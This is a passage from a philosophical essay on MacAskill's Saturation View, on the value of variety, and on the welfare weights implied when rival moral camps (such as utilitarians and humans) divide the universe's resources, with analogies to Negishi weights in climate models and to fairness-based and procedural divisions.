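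The Saturation View also limits gambling. Suppose someone can swap a very good outcome for a 99.9% chance of one with ten times as much well-being, and can repeat the swap as often as they like. Each swap looks attractive on its own, but after 50,000 of them, the chance of getting anything is about one in 5 × 10²¹. There is no good place to stop on the total view, which adds up well-being. There is one on the Saturation View, because eventually a tenfold increase can only add near-duplicates to regions that are already bright.

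### Objections to the value of variety

In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that a world of identical excellent lives is obviously better than a varied one. He says that moving to the varied world makes particular people worse off and nobody better off, and that the extra variety doesn't console them because it benefits nobody.

In his follow-up to the Forethought draft, MacAskill replies that the value of variety concerns the pattern of the whole world, and that anyone who thinks art or nature has value apart from its effects on people must also reject Thornley's principle. He also compares a world to a life. A person who chooses varied experiences over endless repetition of the best one makes some moments worse, but those moments have no legitimate complaint.

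The reply about art and nature shows what Thornley's principle would exclude, but a committed welfarist would gladly exclude it. The comparison with a life depends on treating different people as parts of one person. Someone who chooses a varied life lives all of it, whereas nobody lives through a whole universe. MacAskill accepts the analogy because he thinks the boundaries between persons have little fundamental importance. Many people dislike utilitarianism because they think those boundaries matter a great deal.

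Some commenters doubt that the choice would ever arise. If friendship and other relationships require differences between people, a world of identical people would be worse for the people in it, and the best thing to copy would be a whole community. One commenter suggests that repeating an improved Earth is not obviously worse than a more varied universe. This reply weakens the intuition against monoculture, which seems to depend partly on the repeated unit being small. On the Saturation View, though, once there were enough copies of even the richest Earth, further copies would add almost no value.

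With a fixed stock of resources, a value function can strongly favor variety without having a ceiling. A commenter points out that a logarithm also gives diminishing returns but never stops growing. Suppose ten regions of the map are far apart and each contributes ln(1 + *x*). Spreading 1,000 units evenly over them gives a value of about 46, while putting all 1,000 into one gives about 7. It would take about 10²⁰ units in one region to match the spread. The ceiling is there to block the Repugnant Conclusion and the endless gambles, so a person who accepts those consequences can value variety without it.

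The most serious objection to the Saturation View is that it makes the value of a life depend on strangers. If enough similar people lived in a distant galaxy, one more happy life here would add almost nothing. Philosophers call a theory separable if people whom a choice does not affect make no difference to which option is better. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) argue that a closely related property, additive separability, seems crucial in deciding how much a civilization's survival matters compared with the welfare of people alive now. The Saturation View cannot be separable, because variety is a relation between lives. MacAskill tries to reduce this dependence by assuming that each experience lights only a tiny area and that the saturation function stays nearly straight for a long time. With one function he suggests, illumination at half the ceiling is still within about one part in 10,000 of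 being proportional to intensity. The lives of ancient Egyptians would then hardly affect whether it is better to have a child today.

These assumptions do not help if the universe is infinite and every kind of experience already occurs infinitely often. The whole map would be at its upper limit, and nothing anyone did could improve the world. MacAskill concedes that we may well live in such a universe. He leans toward measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities, so that one more good life still adds an infinitesimal amount. The total view also has a problem with infinite worlds, since adding a finite amount to an infinite sum leaves it unchanged.

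The problem is harder for suffering. If bad experiences saturate too, then on the curve from the nine-cell example, one unit of suffering does about 500,000 times as much harm in an empty cell as in one that already holds 999 units, even though the victim suffers just as much in both cases. If suffering does not saturate, tiny chances of enormous suffering can dominate every decision. MacAskill thinks the difficulty with very bad worlds is the strongest argument against his view, though he adds that any theory with a lower limit on value faces a similar difficulty if it ranks gambles by expected value.

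The Saturation View would not be a neutral way to settle the division between utilitarians and humans either, because saturationists would be one more camp in the negotiation. If the utilitarians filled 99.99% of the universe with one kind of hedonium, they would bring a single region of the map to its ceiling. If the varied lives in the human share brought ten equally important regions halfway to their ceilings, that 0.01% would, on this view, be worth five times as much as all the hedonium. A saturationist would want the utilitarians to vary what they make, and the utilitarians would regard this as a waste.

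### The weights behind a division between camps

Camps that disagree about the map might hope to avoid its weights by dividing the territory. A sceptic can reply that a division always has weights of its own. Take the weighted-sum rule, with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ for two camps whose shares are *s* and 1 − *s*. If both camps' values, *v*₁ and *v*₂, increase at a diminishing rate, the rule picks the division where

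*w*₁*v*₁′(*s*) = *w*₂*v*₂′(1 − *s*)

Here *v*′ is the rate at which a camp's value rises with its share. The condition can also be used to find the weights that a division implies. For any division in which both camps hold something, setting each camp's weight in proportion to 1/*v*′ makes that division the best one. A camp that would gain a great deal from a slightly larger share, but doesn't receive it, therefore has a low implied weight.

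The result holds for any number of camps. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) recount in *Characterizing Pareto Optima* that if the set of possible outcomes is closed and convex, every Pareto optimal outcome maximizes some sum of the parties' values with weights that are zero or positive. (Convex means that any mixture of two possible outcomes is also possible.) The converse can fail when some weights are zero. If one camp has all the weight and nothing more to gain, the sum stays the same however much the other camps get, so some outcomes that maximize it are wasteful. Che and colleagues solve this by maximizing a sequence of sums, each of which breaks ties left by the earlier ones.

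The argument does not cover every agreement. Suppose two linear camps can either give everything to one of them or build a single indivisible project that each values at 45% of its ideal. No weights make the project best, because one camp always has at least half the total weight, and giving that camp everything scores at least 50%. But if the camps can toss a coin for everything, each expects 50%, and both prefer the toss to the project. The argument also fails when the camps hate each other's plans so much that both would prefer an empty universe to an even split, because no positive weights could then make the split best.

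Choosing the 99.99 to 0.01 division still requires weighing the goods. If utilitarian value is linear in resources and human-centred value follows the logarithmic curve with *k* = 10⁴⁰, human value rises about 109 times as fast as utilitarian value at those shares. The division is therefore best only for someone who gives the human-centred view about 1/109 as much weight as the utilitarian view. On these weights, doubling the human share to 0.02% would be a mistake, even though it would bring humans 0.75 percentage points closer to their ideal and move utilitarians only 0.01 points further from theirs.

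The same division has very different implied weights on other curves.

| Human-centred value | Weight of the human view, if the utilitarian view has a weight of 1 |
|---|---|
| Square root | 1/50 |
| Logarithmic, *k* = 10⁴⁰ | 1/109 |
| Logarithmic, *k* = 10²⁰ | 1/217 |
| Levels off, half reached at one part in 90,000 | 1/900 |
| Levels off, half reached at one galaxy | 200 |

In the last row, humans are so close to their ideal that another galaxy would hardly matter to them. Only someone who gave the human view 200 times the weight of the utilitarian one would leave them two million galaxies. So a critic who says the division gives humanity too little weight could be right, and so could one who says it gives too much, depending on how quickly human value levels off.

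### Whether the weights measure anything

One reply is that the figure of 1/109 depends on an arbitrary scale. As Greaves explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, utilities based on choices between gambles have no natural unit, so multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number describes the same preferences. If the human scale ran from 0 to 109 instead of 0 to 1, the division would have equal weights. Greaves also tentatively suggests that "well-being" had no fully settled quantitative meaning before decision theory supplied one.

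This reply defeats the claim that the division implies human flourishing is worth 1/109 as much as hedonium, but the division still involves a choice. On any scale, humans forgo a gain of 0.75% of their ideal so that the utilitarians don't lose 0.01% of theirs. There is no common unit in which to say that this choice is wrong.

Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) look for such a unit in just noticeable differences, the smallest changes a person can detect. As an invented example, suppose the human-centred camp can distinguish 100 steps between nothing and its ideal, the utilitarian camp can distinguish 10,000, and every step counts equally. The human view then has 1/100 of the utilitarian view's weight, and the best human share is about 0.011%, close to Shulman and Bostrom's figure. But a camp could increase its weight by designing members who noticed smaller differences, so for digital minds the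 unit would be at least as open to manipulation as a headcount.

A single division is also very weak evidence about anyone's weights, since any division of this kind fits some set of weights. A second division under different conditions is better evidence. Suppose the usable universe turns out to be a tenth of the expected size. A planner with fixed weights would leave humans the same amount of matter as before, which raises their share to about 0.1%. A treaty that fixes percentages would keep their share at 0.01%, as if the human view had lost nine tenths of its weight, even if nobody had changed their mind about humans. The treaty does not follow any constant set of weights, so the implied weights describe its result at one moment but do not explain it.

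Weights can also change because people have different beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) considers an agent that acts for several people. Harsanyi's fixed weights are enough if those people share the same beliefs. If their beliefs differ, each person's weight should change over time according to how well the agent's observations fit what that person expected. For example, suppose two camps with logarithmic values start with equal weights, and one thinks there is an 80% chance that some distant region is empty while the other thinks there is a 20% chance. A Pareto optimal agreement gives the first camp four times the other's share if the region is empty and a quarter of the other's share if it is not. Both accept these terms in advance because each expects to be right.

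Implied weights become more dangerous when people use them for the next decision. Many models of climate policy, for example, divide the world into regions and assume that an extra dollar adds less utility in a rich region than in a poor one. Maximizing the plain sum of utilities would therefore mean moving income from rich regions to poor ones until all were equal. Modellers prevent this with Negishi weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi. *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton 2010) describes how each region's weight is the inverse of its marginal utility, which is the sceptic's 1/*v*′. If utility is the logarithm of income, a region with an average income of $60,000 gets 20 times the weight per person of a region with $3,000. With these weights, the existing distribution comes out as the best one.

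Stanton objects that most people who use these models have never heard of the weights. The weights also affect more than the distribution they were designed to preserve. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang 2025) finds that, in one widely used model, replacing the Negishi weights with equal weights raises the best uniform carbon price by about 15%. The main reason is that Africa, the poorest region in the model, has the most to lose from climate change, and the Negishi weights make its losses count for less. Lang distinguishes using the weights to simulate how markets would behave from using them to judge whose welfare matters, which needs an ethical defence that simulation does not.

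The same mistake could happen under a treaty. Suppose its administrators consider a project that would raise the utilitarians' value by 0.02 percentage points but carry a 1% chance of destroying everything in the human share. That share gives humans 90% of their ideal, so their expected loss is 0.9 points. Weighted at 1/109, the loss counts as only about 0.008 points, so the administrators approve the project. Under the treaty itself, humans could have refused. The division doesn't require comparing the utilitarians' gain with the humans' loss, but administrators who apply its implied weights make that comparison on the humans' behalf.

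### Fairness and procedure

A second kind of reply is that the shares are based on people's claims. Someone might give two camps with equal claims half the universe each without judging whose plans are better. With one linear camp and one on the logarithmic curve, an even split implies that the logarithmic camp's view has 46 times the weight. Someone who split the universe evenly out of fairness would rightly deny believing this, and the figure only reflects how little the logarithmic camp needs.

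Anyone who appeals to fairness here has to accept that, compared with a 99–1 split, the linear camp gives up 49 percentage points so that the other camp can gain about four. They also have to decide who has claims, which brings back the problem of counting camps and copies. And fairness between equals does not explain a figure like 0.01%. Shulman and Bostrom do not rely on it in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They defend protected human property as a wise compromise that respects uncertainty and reduces conflict, and they leave open whether it would be best according to fundamental moral theory.

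Camps could also accept a procedure while rejecting each other's rankings. Two religious communities may both respect a court's ruling on a boundary without agreeing about God. Che and colleagues show that the weights that make an outcome best can represent either a planner's preferences or the parties' relative power in a series of negotiations. One cannot tell from the final division which of the two produced it.

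Cosmos Institute makes a broader case for procedures. Drawing on John Stuart Mill, it argues that people learn which lives are worth living by trying them, and that no theorist can work out the answer in advance because the people with the relevant knowledge have not yet lived. On this view, variety results from freedom, so nobody needs to give it a weight. This is a good reason not to fix the use of every galaxy now, but it helps less in deciding how to divide them, because a camp with one plan that owns most of the galaxies at the start will also run most of the experiments.

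Camps can often predict which procedure will favour them, just as they can predict which starting holdings would favour them in trade. A camp that expects 71% under one rule and 50% under another will argue for the first, so the dispute about values becomes a dispute about rules. Agreement on a procedure therefore means most when the parties cannot foresee the result, or when they would accept the procedure even after losing. People accept lost elections, but they usually expect to win a later one, whereas a division of the universe might happen only once.

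### Goods, theories and camps

How well these replies work depends on the reason for dividing resources. A single person who values several goods cannot use any of them. She already compares the goods on her own scale, pleasure and beauty have no claim to fair treatment, and she has nobody to bargain with. The weights implied by her division are her own values, so if they look wrong, she has made a mistake and should change the mix.

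If her values are linear in the two goods, the better one gets everything unless they tie exactly, as with a weighted sum of two linear camps. So if she is sure that the universe should contain both, she should conclude that her values are not linear in those goods. She may value variety, or the effect that one good has on the other.

The reply about scales works better for an agent who is unsure which theory is right. If the theories share no common unit, nobody can complain that a division gives one of them too little weight. Lloyd defends shares in proportion to credence on this ground. If there is a common unit, though, the weights implied by proportional shares rarely match the credences. A 60–40 split implies weights of 60 to 40 only if value is logarithmic in resources on both theories. With square-root curves, the same split implies weights of about 55 to 45, and an agent who weighted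 the theories 60 to 40 would divide the resources about 69–31.

The mismatch is largest for linear theories, like those in the banker's case. An agent with 70% credence in hedonism and 30% in an equally linear rival loses 12 percentage points of expected value by splitting the resources 70–30 instead of giving hedonism everything. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify that loss, so the agent needs a further reason to split, such as an aversion to the chance of achieving nothing. If the agent values the square root of the share of each theory's ideal that is achieved, the best split is about 84–16. But that result depends largely on the choice of the square root, which the agent has to defend as a judgement about moral risk.

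The replies about fairness and procedure work best for camps, because camps consist of beings who can have claims and give consent. But if two camps both have linear values, a 50–50 split between them implies equal weights, and so does a 99–1 split, because with equal weights the sum is the same for every division. The sceptic therefore cannot infer the camps' relative importance from their shares, and the sum gives a defender of the 50–50 split no reason to prefer it.

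The defender could apply a curve to the camps' values before adding them up. With equal weights and square roots, the even split becomes the unique best division. But the curve expresses a preference for balance between camps, and a linear camp that rejects this preference will see the even split only as a loss. For a hedonist who thinks the rival's half of the universe is worthless, conceding it is as bad, on the scale of gambles described earlier, as accepting a coin toss between human extinction and the best possible future. A hedonist who could take everything would have to think that fairness, or keeping to an agreed procedure, is worth that much to accept the split.
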